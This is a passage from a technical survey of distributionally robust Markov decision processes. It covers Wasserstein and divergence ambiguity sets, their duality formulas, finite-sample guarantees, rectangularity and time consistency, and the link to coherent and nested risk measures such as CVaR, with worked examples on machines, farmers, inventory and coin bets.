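Under this reduction only the mean matters, so a variance limit around a known mean has no effect on the plan. A limit on the spread around an estimate can change the plan, but only because it keeps the mean close to the estimate. For instance, if the average distance between the breakdown chance of *run* and 0.2 is at most 0.03, the mean is at most 0.23. Yu and Xu's disjoint sets likewise help by ruling out means that nested sets would allow.

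### Tests on machines and a maze

Yu and Xu tested their method on a replacement problem with 50 stages of wear, a discount factor of 0.8 and uncertain costs. Repairing costs about 130. Not repairing at stage 50 costs 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 28. The nominal policy never repaired. The distributionally robust policy, which used an inner interval with a probability of 60% to 70%, repaired at stage 50 because the worst mean cost of not repairing there, by the weighted-average formula, is about 160, while a repair costs at most 143. The robust policy repaired one stage earlier.

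| Policy | Average discounted reward | Computing time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | −0.0018 | 0.6 |
| Robust | −0.0029 | 815 |
| Distributionally robust | −0.0023 | 820 |

The rewards are tiny because the costs come 48 or 49 periods after the start. Yu and Xu prefer the distributionally robust policy because it balances a high mean against a low variance. But their objective ranks policies by average return alone, and the nominal policy did best on that measure. The robust policy's early repair is also hard to explain from the costs they state. Waiting one more period would have cost at most 143, or 114 after discounting, which is less than the average cost of repairing at once.

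In a second experiment, the cost of not repairing at stage 50 had two peaks, at 100 and 140. Xu and Mannor's nested sets led to a repair and an average reward of −0.0023. Disjoint sets around the two peaks led to no repair and a reward of −0.0019. The comparison does not isolate the effect of disjointness, because the disjoint sets also included more information. With the disjoint sets, at least 70% of the probability was near the lower peak. With the nested sets, at least 40% was in the inner interval and at least 60% in the next larger one.

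The last test adapts a path-planning problem from Xu and Mannor's article. An agent crosses a maze of 4 by 21 squares as quickly as possible, and some squares are "shaky" and may send it back to the start. The chance of this is about 0.1 with probability 1 − λ and about 0.2 with probability λ. The nominal policy is computed without this risk, and the robust policy is computed with a chance of 0.3. Xu and Mannor's method uses the information that the chance is between 0.09 and 0.11 with probability 1 − λ, and Yu and Xu's also uses the information about the second peak, near 0.2. Over 3,000 runs, Yu and Xu's policy was the fastest for almost every λ.

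The mean kernel accounts for much of this result. At λ = 0.5 the true mean chance is 0.15. The worst mean is 0.155 when the ambiguity set includes both peaks, but 0.205 if the adversary can put the unexplained half of the probability at 0.3. Yu and Xu's planner did best because it had an almost exact description of the test distribution. A planner with only past observations would first have to estimate that distribution, including the number of peaks and the probability of each.

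## Balls around an estimated distribution: divergences and Wasserstein distance, 2013 to 2026

Many later papers use "distributionally robust" in a different sense from Xu and Mannor and do not treat the transition kernel as random. The planner estimates the distribution of some outcome, such as the next state or the daily demand for a product, and guards against every distribution within a certain distance of the estimate. These distributions form a ball, and a larger radius makes the planner more cautious.

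With finitely many states, this is the robust MDP of 2005 with a new uncertainty set. If U(s, a) is the ball around the estimated next-state distribution, the set is sa-rectangular and the robust Bellman equation holds unchanged. Ou and Bi note that each kind of distributionally robust MDP can often be converted into the other. The previous section showed one direction of this conversion. When the kernel is redrawn at random at every visit, only its mean matters, and the mean kernel also consists of one next-state distribution for each state-action pair.

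### Disturbances with an unknown distribution

When the states form a continuum, a planner rarely sees the same state twice and cannot estimate a separate distribution for each state and action. Control engineers avoid this difficulty by modelling the next state as s′ = f(s, a, ξ), where f is known and ξ is a random disturbance with an unknown distribution. For example, a shop that holds s units, orders a more and faces demand ξ has max(s + a − ξ, 0) units left. Ou and Bi remark that most of the literature assumes such outside randomness, because a shop's orders do not usually affect its customers' demand. The planner can then use one day's demand to work out what would have happened at every stock level and with every order, so the same N observations serve all state-action pairs.

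Let D be a ball around the empirical distribution, which gives each of the N observations a probability of 1/N. The robust Bellman equation becomes

V(s) = max over a of min over μ in D of E[ r(s, a) + γ V(f(s, a, ξ)) ], where ξ has distribution μ.

The adversary in this equation picks a new μ at each step, after seeing the state and the action, so it can choose low demand when the shop is full and high demand when it is empty, although one distribution governs both situations. The recursion can therefore be too pessimistic, but its value is still a lower bound on what the policy earns under any single distribution in D.

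### Divergence balls and outcomes missing from the data

Relative entropy, the chi-square distance and total variation belong to one family, the φ-divergences. Ben-Tal and colleagues used balls of this type for one-stage problems in a 2013 article. For a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0, the divergence of p from the estimate p₀ is

D_φ(p‖p₀) = Σ p₀(s′) φ( p(s′)/p₀(s′) ).

The choice φ(t) = t log t gives relative entropy, (t − 1)² gives the chi-square distance and |t − 1|/2 gives total variation.

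One derivation gives the lowest expected value for the whole family. Suppose that p lies in the ball of radius β and has positive probability only where p₀ does. Write t(s′) for the ratio p(s′)/p₀(s′). For any λ > 0 and any number η,

Σ p(s′) v(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′) v(s′) + λ( D_φ(p‖p₀) − β ) + η( 1 − Σ p(s′) ),

because the second term on the right is at most zero and the third is exactly zero. Collecting the terms for each state turns the right-hand side into

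η − λβ + Σ p₀(s′) [ t(s′)( v(s′) − η ) + λ φ(t(s′)) ].

Each square bracket is at least its minimum over t ≥ 0. Let φ\*(y) be the maximum of ty − φ(t) over t ≥ 0. Then

Σ p(s′) v(s′) ≥ η − λβ − λ Σ p₀(s′) φ\*( (η − v(s′))/λ ).

By convex duality, the highest bound of this form equals the lowest expected value in the ball whenever β is positive. The planner therefore searches over two numbers, λ and η, instead of S probabilities. For relative entropy, φ\*(y) is exp(y − 1). The best η then has a closed form, leaving only the search over λ that Iyengar, Nilim and El Ghaoui used. For the chi-square distance, φ\*(y) is y + y²/4 as long as y is at least −2, which gives Iyengar's formula, E[v] − √(β · Var[v]).

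Every distribution in a relative-entropy or chi-square ball around raw data gives zero probability to outcomes not yet observed, as in the example of the machine that ran for 20 periods without a breakdown. If the machine's true chance of a breakdown is 0.05 per period, it will run 20 periods without one 36% of the time, and the ball will then exclude the true distribution.

This always happens when the disturbance is continuous. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to each of the N observed values, so it is infinitely far from the empirical distribution, and the ball contains only reweighted versions of the sample. Total variation allows new outcomes, but the distance between any continuous distribution and a finite sample is 1, the maximum, so a total-variation ball that contains the true distribution contains every distribution.

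Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, gave the absence of continuous distributions from φ-divergence balls as one reason to use another distance. The other reason is that φ-divergences ignore how far apart two outcomes are. If a shop's recorded demands run from 90 to 110 units, a relative-entropy ball rules out both an unrecorded demand of 95 and one of 10,000, and a total-variation ball allows both equally easily.

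### Wasserstein distance and its dual

The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest cost of turning one into the other by moving probability, when moving an amount m over a distance d costs m × d:

W(p, q) = min over γ of Σ γ(x, y) d(x, y).

Here γ(x, y) is the amount moved from x to y. The amounts leaving x must add up to p(x), and the amounts arriving at y must add up to q(y). This is the distance of order 1. The distance of order k replaces d(x, y) with d(x, y)ᵏ and takes the kth root of the total.

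If every pair of states is at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance is the total variation distance. Otherwise, the adversary uses more of the radius to move probability to a more distant state. Suppose the burned-down state from the earlier total-variation example is at distance 10 from the machine's other states, and the estimated chance of fire is zero. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2 then allows a chance of fire of at most 0.02, compared with 0.2 for a total-variation ball. However, the planner has to choose the distances, and there is often no obvious scale for comparing a breakdown with a fire.

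To find the lowest expected value in the ball, let s₁, …, s_N be the sampled next states and θ the radius. Take any distribution p in the ball, with a plan that moves the sample to p at a cost of at most θ. For any λ ≥ 0, adding λ × (cost − θ) to the expected value of v under p cannot raise it. The result is the average of v(s′) + λ d(s′, sᵢ) over all the probability moved from sᵢ to s′, minus λθ. Replacing each term by its minimum over s′ gives

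E_p[v] ≥ (1/N) Σᵢ min over s′ of [ v(s′) + λ d(s′, sᵢ) ] − λθ.

Call the right-hand side h(λ). The number λ is a price per unit of distance, and the adversary moves a sample point only if the fall in value is larger than the price of the move. When λ is very high, no point moves. As λ falls, the points move farther on average, until at some price the total cost reaches θ. At that price one or more points may have two equally good destinations, and the adversary can divide their probability so that the cost is exactly θ. The resulting distribution lies in the ball and has an expected value of h(λ), so the bound is exact. If moving every point to the lowest-value state costs less than θ, the best price is λ = 0. In all cases,

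min over p in the ball of E_p[v] = max over λ ≥ 0 of h(λ).

In the machine example, let Working and Broken be at distance 1, and take a radius of 0.2 around the estimated breakdown chance of 0.2 for *run*. Under the policy of always running, the worst-case values are 20.6 for Working and −1.5 for Broken, a difference of 22.1. If λ is below 22.1, the adversary moves every Working point to Broken, and h(λ) is −1.5 + 0.6λ. If λ is above 22.1, the adversary moves nothing, and h(λ) is 16.2 − 0.2λ. The maximum of h is 11.76, at λ = 22.1, where the two lines meet. This is the expected value for a breakdown chance of 0.4, the same as with the relative-entropy ball.

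The distances matter once there are more than two states. In the earlier three-state example, states A, B and C have values 100, 60 and 20, and the estimated expected value is 72. If the states lie on a line in that order, one unit apart, moving probability toward C lowers the expected value by 40 per unit of distance, so the adversary in a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.2 can lower it by 8, to 64. A total-variation ball of the same radius lowered it to 56, because total variation counts moving probability from A to C the same as moving it from A to B. In general, if v changes by at most L per unit of distance, the adversary in a Wasserstein ball of radius θ can lower its expected value by at most Lθ.

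### Wasserstein balls over models

*A Convex Optimization Approach to Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, 2017) uses a ball of distributions over models, as in Xu and Mannor's work. For each state, the planner has N sampled tables of transition probabilities and rewards, and the adversary may choose any distribution over tables within distance θ of this sample. Nature draws a new table at each visit to the state.

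The same duality turns the Bellman equation into a joint maximisation over λ and the planner's mixture of actions. Yang proved that the objective is concave, so standard convex optimisation finds the best mixture. Each evaluation of the objective requires one small minimisation per sampled table, and separate computers can solve these in parallel. The worst distribution consists of N equally likely tables, each a shifted version of one sampled table.

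The best λ measures how sensitive the plan is to the radius θ. With the distance of order 1, a small increase in θ lowers the value of the current step at the rate λ if the next-state values stay fixed. A higher order k raises the value, contrary to what Yang states, because the distance of order k never falls as k rises, so a ball of fixed radius gets smaller.

As in Xu and Mannor's model, only the mean table affects the return. If the distance comes from a norm, such as the Euclidean norm, every distribution in Yang's ball has a mean table within θ of the average sampled table. The model is therefore close to an ordinary robust MDP with a ball around that average, and the scatter of the samples has little effect on the plan.

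Yang tested the method on an air conditioner that the controller can switch on or off every five minutes. The state is the indoor temperature, from 18 to 23 °C in steps of a quarter of a degree, and the occupants' preferences and behavior are uncertain. Starting from 21 °C, the worst-case reward of the ordinary policy was 21% lower than that of the robust one. Under the worst distribution in a ball of radius 0.1, the robust policy brought the room to the preferred 20.5 °C and the ordinary one did not. The test shows how much the ordinary policy can lose in the worst case, which the robust policy is designed for, but it does not compare the two under a plausible true distribution.

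### Wasserstein control of continuous systems

Yang's 2018 paper put the ball around a sample of disturbances w₁, …, w_N. With rewards instead of costs and the distance of order 1, its Bellman equation is

V(s) = max over a and λ ≥ 0 of { r(s, a) − λθ + (1/N) Σᵢ min over w of [ γ V(f(s, a, w)) + λ d(w, wᵢ) ] }.

This version requires choosing only an action and a price, instead of searching over the adversary's infinitely many distributions. The minimum over w can still be hard to find, because w ranges over a continuum and V can have any shape. A computer also has to approximate V on a grid of states.

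Linear systems with quadratic costs do not need a grid. For these, Yang dropped the ball and fixed the price λ, as Hansen and Sargent had done with relative entropy. In one dimension, let y be the next state in the absence of a disturbance and let Px² be the worst-case future cost from state x. If the price applies to squared distance, the adversary moves the observation wᵢ to the w that maximises γP(y + w)² − λ(w − wᵢ)², which is

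w = (λwᵢ + γPy) / (λ − γP).

With γ = 0.9, P = 1 and λ = 9, the adversary stretches every observed disturbance by 11% and adds 0.11y, which pushes the system further from zero. The penalty λ must be greater than γP, because otherwise the adversary's gain has no limit. The best control is still proportional to the state, and a Riccati equation gives the factor. As λ grows, the factor approaches that of the ordinary controller. The disturbances need not follow a normal distribution. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Partially Observable Linear Stochastic Systems* (2022) extends the approach to systems whose state is only partly observed.

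### What the Bellman equation needs on general state spaces

The maximum over actions always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, but it may not exist on a continuum. Suppose a tank is empty, raising the level by a costs a, and the owner receives 10 if the level ends strictly above zero. Every positive a is worse than a smaller positive one, and a = 0 earns nothing, so the jump in the reward at zero leaves no best action.

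The adversary's choices raise a second difficulty. The planner can compute expected values only if the next-state distribution is a measurable function of the state and action, which roughly means that it is regular enough to integrate. Even if a worst distribution exists for every state and action, choosing one arbitrarily for each of uncountably many pairs could produce a function that is not measurable. Measurable selection theorems give conditions under which the choices can be made so that the function is measurable.

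*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Hafsi, Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) relies on conditions from a 2023 paper by Neufeld and co-authors. The conditions require continuous rewards and compact state and action spaces (closed and bounded, for sets of numbers or vectors). Each U(s, a) must be nonempty and compact and change continuously with s and a, so that close pairs have similar sets.

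The proof works backwards from the final reward, which is continuous. If the next period's value function is continuous, its worst expected value over U(s, a) is attained and is continuous in s and a. A measurable selection theorem then gives a worst distribution for each state-action pair, and these distributions together form a transition kernel. Averaging over the actions of a continuous policy gives a continuous value function for the current period, and the argument repeats. As with finitely many states, the sets must be independent across states, actions and periods. According to Hafsi and colleagues, Neufeld and co-authors also showed that Wasserstein balls of fixed radius meet the conditions when the estimated next-state distribution varies continuously with the state and action.

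Yang's conditions for the infinite horizon also cover unbounded rewards, which need a modified contraction argument. Rewards may grow in proportion to a weight that depends on the state, such as 1 plus the investor's wealth. If the expected weight grows by at most a factor b per step under every distribution in the ball, and γb is below 1, the Bellman operator shrinks weighted distances between value functions by the factor γb. With γ = 0.9, an investor whose expected wealth can grow by up to 10% per period has γb = 0.99, just below the limit. At 12% the product is 1.008 and the argument fails. A larger ball can break the proof because it contains distributions with higher growth as well as worse ones.

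### Guarantees from finite data

A planner who treats the empirical distribution of N observations as the true distribution tends to overestimate the plan's value, as happened with the mail-order company's records. In a disturbance model, the robust policy earns at least V(s) from starting state s whenever the true distribution μ lies in the ball D. If D contains μ with probability 0.95, then with the same probability the guarantee holds for every starting state and any number of periods.

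Estimating a disturbance model has an advantage over estimating the kernel row by row because there is only one distribution to estimate. With separate rows, each row needs a much higher confidence level for the whole kernel to reach 95%.

The radius has to shrink slowly enough to keep μ inside the ball. Yang used a known inequality for distributions with light tails, where extreme values are very rare. With the distance of order 1, the required radius falls like 1/√N for a disturbance in one dimension and like N^(−1/m) in m dimensions, for m of 3 or more. Halving the radius takes four times the data in one dimension and about 1,000 times the data in ten. The constants in the formula also depend on the unknown distribution and usually make the radius too large, so Yang recommends choosing the radius by resampling or cross-validation. The theorem does not cover a radius chosen that way.

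Yang tested the guarantee on an investor who divides wealth each period among consumption, a safe asset that returns 1.02 and a risky asset whose return is normal with mean 1.08 and standard deviation 0.1. The radius is easy to interpret because it is in the same units as the return. An investor who cared only about expected wealth would subtract the radius from the average observed return and buy the risky asset only if the result was above 1.02.

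With 20 observations, the best radius was 0.02, close to the standard error of the average return, 0.022. Smaller radii gave too little protection, and larger ones made the investor too cautious. With 10 observations, the robust policy scored 8% better on fresh data than the policy that treated the sample as the true distribution, and the gap shrank as the sample grew. But Yang used the radius that performed best out of sample, which a real investor could not know, so the 8% is a best case.

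Ramani (2026), in *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, asked which properties of a distance such results need. Borel spaces are a very general class that includes finite sets, intervals and vectors. Ramani assumes continuous dynamics, bounded continuous rewards and compact sets of actions, and proves the following for any distance with suitable properties:

- The robust value and the true value of the robust policy both converge to the best possible value as N grows, if the radius shrinks to zero and closeness in the chosen distance implies that expected values of continuous bounded functions are close.
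- The robust value is a lower bound on what the policy earns, with the chosen confidence, if some radius makes the ball contain the truth with that confidence.
- If the dynamics and rewards also change only gradually, the policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most a constant times the radius, for the Wasserstein distance. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, that constant is at least 200.

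The constant is so large that the shortfall bound is useful mainly for showing how fast the error falls. For continuous disturbances, Ramani gives explicit radii for the Wasserstein distance and two related distances. Only approximate radii are available for relative entropy and the chi-square distance, and only when there are finitely many outcomes. *Robust Markov Decision Processes with Data-Driven, Distance-Based Ambiguity Sets* (2022) reports numerical experiments in which several distances led to solvable problems and good results on new data.

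Ramani also gives an example in which planning without a ball cannot provide such a guarantee. The estimated value of the ordinary plan is a valid bound on its true value with probability 0.75 for two observations and 0.5 for any odd number. For larger even numbers the probability falls toward 0.5. More data therefore bring the estimate closer to the true value without making it more likely to be a valid bound. A fair coin that pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails gives the same probabilities. The average payment in the sample is at most the true average of 1/2 with probability 3/4 after two tosses, and with probability 1/2 after any odd number.

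Another of Ramani's theorems covers a policy that the planner computes from samples of one distribution and then uses under another. The bound on the shortfall has one term that vanishes with more data and a smaller radius, and another, proportional to the distance between the two distributions, that does not. If the planner knows that this distance is at most κ, adding κ to the radius of a Wasserstein ball keeps the new distribution inside it with the original confidence, because the distance obeys the triangle inequality. This argument fails for relative entropy, which does not obey the triangle inequality.

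### Improving a policy by gradient steps

Large reinforcement learning systems often use policy gradients, which adjust the parameters of a randomised policy in the direction that raises its return. With an adversary, changing the policy also changes the worst-case kernel, so it is not obvious how to compute that direction. Hafsi and colleagues showed how to compute it for finite-horizon problems with Wasserstein balls around each next-state distribution.

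Their argument works because the ball does not depend on the policy. If there is only one worst distribution, a small change in the policy moves it slightly, but this has no first-order effect on the minimum, so the planner can hold that distribution fixed when differentiating the next-state values. If several distributions tie for worst, the worst-case value has a kink, and its derivative in a given direction is the lowest derivative among the tied distributions. For finitely many states and actions, Hafsi and colleagues use this result in an algorithm that never lowers the worst-case return. The algorithm ends up near policies that no small change can improve to first order, though these need not be the best overall.

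One of their tests is a ten-round betting game on tosses of a coin that the player believes to be fair. The state is the number of heads in the last ten tosses. The player can bet that the next ten will have more heads, bet that they will have fewer, or abstain. A correct bet earns 1, and a wrong bet or a tie loses 1.

| Wasserstein radius | States in which the player bets |
|---|---|
| 0 | All except 5 |
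| 0.5 | 0 to 2 and 8 to 10 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 9 and 10 |
| 2 | None |

The learned policies match those that Neufeld and co-authors had found. The last round can be checked by hand. After a block with three heads, a bet on more heads wins with probability 0.828 and earns 0.656 on average, since a tie counts as a loss. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary first moves all the probability of four heads, 0.205, to three heads, a distance of 1. The remaining 0.295 of the radius lets it move a probability of 0.147 from five heads to three, a distance of 2. Both moves turn wins into losses, so they lower the average payoff by twice the probability moved, or 0.705. The bet now earns about −0.05, so the player abstains.

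Hafsi and colleagues simulated 100,000 rounds for a range of true biases. The cautious policies earned less when the coin was nearly fair but did better when it was far from fair. For example, if the true chance of heads is 0.3, the bet after three heads loses 0.30 on average.

But a coin that biased lies outside the ball of radius 0.5, which contains only coins with a chance of heads between 0.45 and 0.55. Even at 0.45, the bet earns 0.47. The adversary makes the bet unprofitable by choosing a distribution that ten independent tosses of one coin could not produce. A player who is sure that one coin generates every block should put an interval on its bias instead. The Wasserstein ball suits a player who doubts the model, for example because the tosses may not be independent.

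## When the adversary chooses, and the link to risk measures, 2010 to 2026

In the Wasserstein models, as in most robust models that planners can solve, the adversary chooses a new distribution at every step. But a planner who lists the distributions that might govern a sequence of events often means that one of them is true throughout. The two problems can have different values and lead to different plans.

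Suppose a farmer's crop will be worth 10 if exactly one of the next two days is wet, and nothing otherwise. The weather on each day is independent of the other, and each day's chance of rain lies between 0.3 and 0.5. If the adversary must name both chances in advance, the worst choice for the farmer is 0.3 for both days. The probability of exactly one wet day is then 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the crop is worth 4.2 on average.

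If the adversary can wait for the first day's weather, it picks 0.5 for the second day after rain, which makes the crop worth 5, and 0.3 after a dry day, which makes it worth 3. For the first day it picks 0.3, and the value at the start is

0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.6.

This lower figure guards against weather that the farmer has ruled out, in which tomorrow's chance of rain depends on whether it rains today.

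Now suppose that a buyer will pay 3.5 for the crop after the first day:

| Plan | Value with one worst distribution | Value with a new worst case each day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the crop | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Sell after a dry day, keep after a wet one | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| Sell in either case | 3.5 | 3.5 |

When the worst case is a single distribution for both days, the farmer plans to keep the crop. But after a dry first day the crop guarantees only 3, so the farmer abandons the plan and sells, as the bettor with Ellsberg's urn abandoned a plan.

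A method of valuing plans is time consistent, or dynamically consistent in Epstein and Schneider's term, if it rules out such reversals. Here, selling after a dry day is better than keeping the crop if the first day is dry and equally good if the first day is wet, yet it has the lower value at the start. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that time consistency is equivalent to a recursion in which valuing tomorrow's values gives the same number as valuing the final payoff directly. The step-by-step method satisfies this recursion by construction, but it gives a farmer who is sure that the days are independent a guarantee of 3.95 instead of 4.2.

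### Shapiro's rectangular sets

Epstein and Schneider had defined a rectangular set by its construction, as a set that contains every combination of its one-step distributions. Shapiro (2014), in *Rectangular sets of probability measures*, started from the calculation instead. Let M be a set of distributions over sequences of events and Z the final payoff. With rewards instead of Shapiro's costs, and two stages,

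min over Q in M of E_Q[Z] ≥ min over Q in M of E_Q[ min over Q′ in M of E_Q′[Z | first stage] ].

On the left, the adversary uses one distribution throughout. On the right, it may switch to another after the first stage, so the right side cannot exceed the left. Shapiro calls M rectangular for a class of payoffs if the two sides are equal for every payoff in the class.

Shapiro proved that a rectangular set in this sense exists for any M, provided the right-hand side is finite. The single worst expectation over such a set equals the right-hand side for every payoff. In the farmer's case, the set lets the second day's chance of rain depend on the first day's weather. The set is not unique, because adding mixtures of its members or removing some of them may leave every worst expectation unchanged.

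Under this definition, whether a set is rectangular also depends on the payoffs. Suppose a shop knows only that the demand on each day is between 0 and 200 with a mean of 80, that the days are independent, and that its payoff is concave in the demands. A concave function lies on or above the straight line between its endpoints, so the worst distribution puts probability 0.4 on 200 and 0.6 on 0, whatever happened the day before. The same distribution is therefore worst at every step, and the two sides are equal. If the payoffs are not concave, the same set can fail to be rectangular. The farmer's example shows that independence alone does not make a set rectangular, and *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (2013) finds the same failure in inventory problems with independent demands.

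Li and Shapiro (2023), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov Decision Processes*, extended the comparison to MDPs. In their game, the adversary picks a kernel from the ambiguity set in each state as the process reaches it. The dynamic programming equations for this game hold for any closed ambiguity set. In their static formulation, the adversary must commit to a kernel for all states at once. The two problems have the same value if a single kernel is worst in every state and for every action.

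Sa-rectangular sets always contain such a kernel, but other sets may too. If a cold winter raises a machine's chance of breaking down at all ten stages of wear together, the set of possible kernels links the states and is not rectangular. But the coldest winter is the worst case at every stage, so the recursion is exact. Whether the recursion stays exact depends on the rewards, so a planner who changes them has to check again.

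### What the adversary sees before it moves

An adversary who chooses at every step may or may not see the planner's action in that step before choosing. Suppose a street vendor can stock umbrellas or sunglasses for the day, and earns 10 if the stock suits the weather and nothing otherwise. The chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the adversary sees the stock before choosing the chance of rain, the vendor can guarantee only 3 on average, with or without randomising. If the adversary must choose without seeing the stock, the vendor can guarantee an average of 5 by tossing a fair coin to decide what to stock.

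Shapiro and Li (2024), in *Distributionally robust stochastic optimal control*, model the second situation. The controller and the adversary move at the same time, and the adversary chooses the distribution of an outside disturbance, which does not depend on the controller's action. Randomising can therefore help, but they show that it does not when the controls form a convex set, the costs are convex and the next state is a linear function of the state and the control, plus a constant. An ordinary inventory problem meets these conditions if the shop can order any quantity up to a limit, but the stall's problem does not, because the stall cannot stock a mixture.

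Grand-Clément sorts adversaries by what they know when they choose the kernel for the current period. The kernel may change over time but must always come from the same set U, which need not be rectangular.

| What the adversary sees before choosing | Set that gives the same problem | Does a Bellman equation over states hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The current state and action | The smallest sa-rectangular set containing U | Yes |
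| The current state only | The smallest s-rectangular set containing U | Yes |
| Neither | U itself | Yes if U is s-rectangular, but not in general |

An adversary who knows both the state and the action chooses only one row of the kernel at each step. It can take that row from any member of U and switch to a different member at the next step, so every combination of rows is available over the course of the process. An adversary who knows only the state must choose the rows for all the actions in that state from a single member of U.

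An adversary who sees neither is weaker. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two states and one action, and the reward is 1 whenever the process stays where it is. One kernel always sends the process to the first state, another always sends it to the second, and the adversary may also use mixtures of the two. Suppose a fair coin picks the starting state and γ is 0.9.

An adversary who sees the state always picks the kernel that moves the process, so the return is 0. An adversary who does not see the state must guess in the first period, which gives an expected reward of 0.5. After that, it can infer the state from its own last choice, so the return stays at 0.5. For an adversary who must keep one kernel forever, an even mixture is optimal, and the return is 5.

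When the adversary does not see the state and U is not s-rectangular, it has to act on its beliefs about the state, much as the decision maker does in a partially observable MDP. For a fixed stationary policy, a recursion over these beliefs still gives the worst-case return, but the planner's best policy may need to change over time. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, the best stationary policy guarantees 0.300 and a policy that treats the first period differently guarantees 0.3125.

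### When the two sides have different information

Whether the robust Bellman equation gives the right value also depends on what the planner knows. In *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2023) varied whether the planner and the adversary could each use the whole history, only the date and current state, or only the current state. They combined the nine resulting pairings with four settings: sa-rectangular sets, convex s-rectangular sets, s-rectangular sets that may not be convex, and s-rectangular sets with a planner who cannot randomise. For each of the 36 cases, they either proved that the equation gives the right value or found a counterexample.

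Eighteen of the cases follow from the earlier argument that the order of play does not matter. If the equation has the same solution whether the planner or the adversary moves first within each step, that solution is the right value however much either side remembers. The condition holds for all sa-rectangular sets, and for all convex s-rectangular sets if the planner can randomise.

The equation fails in five of the remaining 18 cases, and in all five the planner has more memory than the adversary:

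| Setting | Planner's memory | Adversary's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Set not convex, planner may randomise | History | Current state |
| Set not convex, planner may randomise | Date and state | Current state |
| Planner cannot randomise | History | Current state |
| Planner cannot randomise | Date and state | Current state |
| Planner cannot randomise | History | Date and state |

Wang and colleagues trace the failures to the planner's ability to learn about the adversary, as in the earlier example with two possible kernels, where the planner learns from its first move. Memory can also replace randomising, as it did for the owner who alternated between running and maintaining the machine. A planner who is not allowed to randomise can base its choice on a past chance event, which works against an adversary who does not see the past.

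Wang and colleagues recommend an adversary without memory when the real system is an MDP with unknown probabilities, and one with memory when hidden variables affect the system, because the system's behavior will then seem to depend on the past. For a planner with memory who faces an adversary without it, they construct a policy that learns while it acts and whose performance approaches the best possible as γ approaches 1.

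### Risk measures as worst-case expectations

The max-min objective does not account for bad luck under a known model. Researchers in finance developed a separate theory for this, and it leads to the same equations.

A risk measure ρ turns a random return X into a single number. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath called a risk measure coherent if it meets four conditions, which for returns are as follows:

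- If X is at least as high as Y in every case, ρ(X) is at least ρ(Y).
- Adding a sure amount c to the return adds c to ρ.
- Multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies ρ by the same number.
- A mixture of two returns has a ρ at least as high as the same mixture of their separate values, so diversifying never hurts.

If there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure has the form

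ρ(X) = min over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[X],

where 𝒬 is a closed, convex set of probability distributions. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula with a utility equal to the amount of money. The difference is that a planner using ρ may know the true distribution P₀ perfectly well.

The best-known example is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level λ, the average of the worst fraction λ of outcomes. Its set 𝒬 contains every distribution that gives each outcome at most 1/λ times its probability under P₀. At level 0.5, the adversary may double any probability. In the three-state example, the next states are worth 20, 60 and 100 and have probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The adversary doubles the first two probabilities, which leaves 0 for the third. The expected value is then 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 60 = 44, which equals the average over the worse half of the outcomes.

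### Ruszczyński's nested measures and the machine

Grand-Clément shows that applying CVaR to the total return amounts to solving a robust problem in which the ratios of the adversary's transition probabilities to the estimated ones must have a product of at most 1/λ along every path. The adversary's choice at one step therefore limits its choices at all the others, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular and a recursion over states does not solve the problem.

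In 2010 Andrzej Ruszczyński published an alternative for MDPs that builds on conditional risk measures, which he and Shapiro had introduced in 2006. The planner applies the risk measure anew at each step, to the value of the next state:

V(s) = max over a of ρ( r(s, a) + γ V(s′) ), where s′ is drawn from the estimated kernel.

If ρ is coherent, replacing it with its worst-case form turns this equation into the robust Bellman equation. U(s, a) contains the next-state distributions that ρ allows for that state and action, so the uncertainty set is sa-rectangular. The right-hand side is a contraction even if ρ meets only the first two of the four conditions.

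In the machine example, the estimated breakdown chances are 0.2 for *run* and 0.05 for *maintain*. Applying CVaR at level 0.5 to each step lets the adversary double each chance, to 0.4 and 0.1, or lower it to 0. These ranges are the same as in the section on the robust Bellman equation, so the owner should again maintain the machine, and a Working machine is again worth 38.5.

The two owners mean different things by 38.5. Shapiro and Li point out that the game and the risk-averse model have the same equations, values and optimal policies, but the next state is drawn from the adversary's distribution in the game and from the estimated one in the risk-averse model. The robust owner fears that the chance of a breakdown under maintenance really is 0.1. The risk-averse owner is sure it is 0.05 and expects 48.8 on average, but gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

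Other uncertainty sets also correspond to risk measures. The relative-entropy ball of radius −log λ corresponds to the entropic value-at-risk at level λ. The ball of radius 0.105, in which the breakdown chance of *run* could rise from 0.2 to 0.4, corresponds to a level of about 0.9.

### The price of nesting

A nested risk measure lets the adversary distort the probabilities again at every step, so the caution compounds. The chance that a machine under *run* breaks down in all of its first three working periods is 0.2³, or 0.008. CVaR at level 0.5 on the total return lets the adversary at most double this chance, to 0.016, while CVaR at the same level on each step lets it double each factor, raising the chance to 0.4³, or 0.064.

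The result also depends on when the planner learns the outcomes, even if the distribution of the payment stays the same. Suppose a payment of 100 depends on two fair coin tosses, and the planner receives it unless both show tails. If the planner learns both results at once, CVaR at level 0.5 is 50, because the worse half of the outcomes consists of equal parts 0 and 100. If the planner sees one toss today and the other tomorrow, the nested measure gives 0. After tails today, the worse half of tomorrow's outcomes pays 0, and tails is the worse half of today's outcomes.

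Applying CVaR to the total gives 50 either way, but it is not time consistent. Suppose the planner may exchange the second toss for a sure 10 if the first comes up tails. At the start, planning to exchange is worth 10, while planning to keep the second toss is worth 50. But after tails, the second toss is worth 0, so the planner takes the 10.

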